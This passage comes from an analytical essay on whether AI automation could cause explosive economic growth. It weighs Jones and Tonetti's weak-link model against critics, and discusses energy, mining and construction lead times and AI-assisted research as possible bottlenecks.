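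Jones and Tonetti based their projections on American data since 1950. To measure automation, they had an AI research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They estimated that, across private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They call this measurement of automation "heroic", with good reason, since the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1 if the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate.

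In their first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The first scenario is less pessimistic about the long run than it looks. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at

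Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly new ideas and automation feed back into further growth. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.95 for Φ gives 19% a year. A value of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.97 would give 32%. No available data can distinguish such values, so the model can't rule out explosive growth in the long run. Its firmer result is that growth takes many decades to speed up.

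The effect of weak links can vary greatly with how much work machines take over. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 and assumes machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of work automated | Increase in output if workers don't move | Increase in output if they do |
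|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 720-fold |

Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work is one third, so even perfect AI office workers might add less than a fifth to output if nobody changed jobs. Most of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks, so Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

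Critics expect this to happen sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and expects later limits to come from things like energy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, though he says he hasn't built such a model.

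*The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu, covered the same point. Clancy argued that companies have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and that they spent ever more on research during the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, while one AI system could take over many tasks at once. Clancy gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance once AI could do most or all human work, and Besiroglu gave it 65%.

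Clancy's history is good evidence against expecting growth to rise in step with automation, but weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything, because no earlier technology came close to that. The speed of automation may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

Weak links made of human labour are what remains of the old bottleneck, the supply of people, rather than a new one. Erdil and Besiroglu's 40% is conditional on AI having already removed that old bottleneck, so Jones and Tonetti's results should lower only the estimated chance that AI soon makes labour accumulable. Lowering the 40% as well would count the same obstacle twice.

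### Energy, mines and queues

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when growing demand would meet physical limits on energy. If demand grows at a constant rate r, the time left is

t = k / r

where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the limit and present demand, for limits on the yearly use of energy. For all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, k is 9.1. For the waste heat that would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, it is about 10. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand, the planet would reach that temperature in 67 years.

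The arithmetic is sound, but the 67-year figure assumes that all energy use grows at the rate of data centres from the start. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the date would be later even if their growth never slowed. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect higher electricity prices and more efficient computers to slow the growth in demand. The limits they describe would end explosive growth after some decades but would not prevent it from starting.

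The speed of construction is a more immediate concern. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the world would have to add 190 exajoules of yearly supply in the first year, about 14 times what it would add at the average growth rate of the past sixty years. Energy companies would have to build power plants, lay cables and expand fuel supplies at that pace before the faster growth brought in the money to pay for them.

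Mines have especially long lead times, often well over a decade in all. Suppose a mine ties up money for 7.5 years on average before it produces anything. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, the same money invested elsewhere would have grown about sevenfold, so mining would in effect need about seven times as much capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tested a tenfold increase in capital needs, which reduced maximum growth from 120% to 104% a year for iron and most other ores.

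Long lead times would therefore do little harm to an economy that planned for them. But growth might accelerate before anyone has started the mines. Metal prices would then rise sharply, and manufacturers would have to rely on scrap, substitutes and existing mines for perhaps ten years. This temporary limit could keep growth below 30% in the years when forecasters expect it to accelerate.

Data centre builders already face shorter versions of this problem. In 2026 they are waiting for grid connections and for chip packaging, in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. These shortages are not yet bottlenecks in the sense used here, because high prices lead companies to build more packaging plants and power lines. But an economy growing 30% a year would become almost four times larger during a five-year wait for a grid connection. Waits that only delay projects today could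 then hold back growth after every expansion, unless companies learned to build much faster or generate power on site.

### Does AI make limits easier to remove?

A large supply of artificial researchers could help people find substitutes and design faster construction methods. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what happens if laboratories and equipment don't grow along with the number of researchers. They calculate that making technology advance ten times as fast would initially take about 3.7 times more cognitive work than if thinking alone were enough. They expect AI to supply far more than that, and to use some of it for better experiments, simulations and new uses of old data.

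Their calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though with diminishing returns. If thinking and equipment complement each other as strongly as Jones and Tonetti's tasks do, a fixed number of laboratories would limit the pace of research however many AI researchers there were. The estimate is therefore most convincing for research that relies on mathematics or simulation, and less convincing for research that needs long physical tests.

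AI could also make new limits more likely, because an economy of machines would need more chips, electricity and metals and would have less time to fix a shortage. For nitrogen fertiliser, AI might have found Haber's reaction much sooner, but people would still have had to build and test equipment that could withstand the pressure.

The balance probably differs by type of limit. AI should help most where a new idea is needed, such as a replacement for a scarce metal. It should help less where people must wait for construction, permits or physical tests, and those delays matter most when growth is fast. Erdil and Besiroglu give more weight to the first effect. They suggest that the more powerful intelligence turns out to be, the easier it becomes to get around all the bottlenecks.

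A factor of three in favour of no nearby bottleneck seems too high on present evidence. Land and energy leave enough room for a quick acceleration, but the most detailed calculation of industrial growth gives a maximum close to 30% once people consume part of the output. A factor between 1.5 and 2 is easier to defend. It lowers the chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster from 40% to between 25% and 31%, which is near the top of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu call unlikely.
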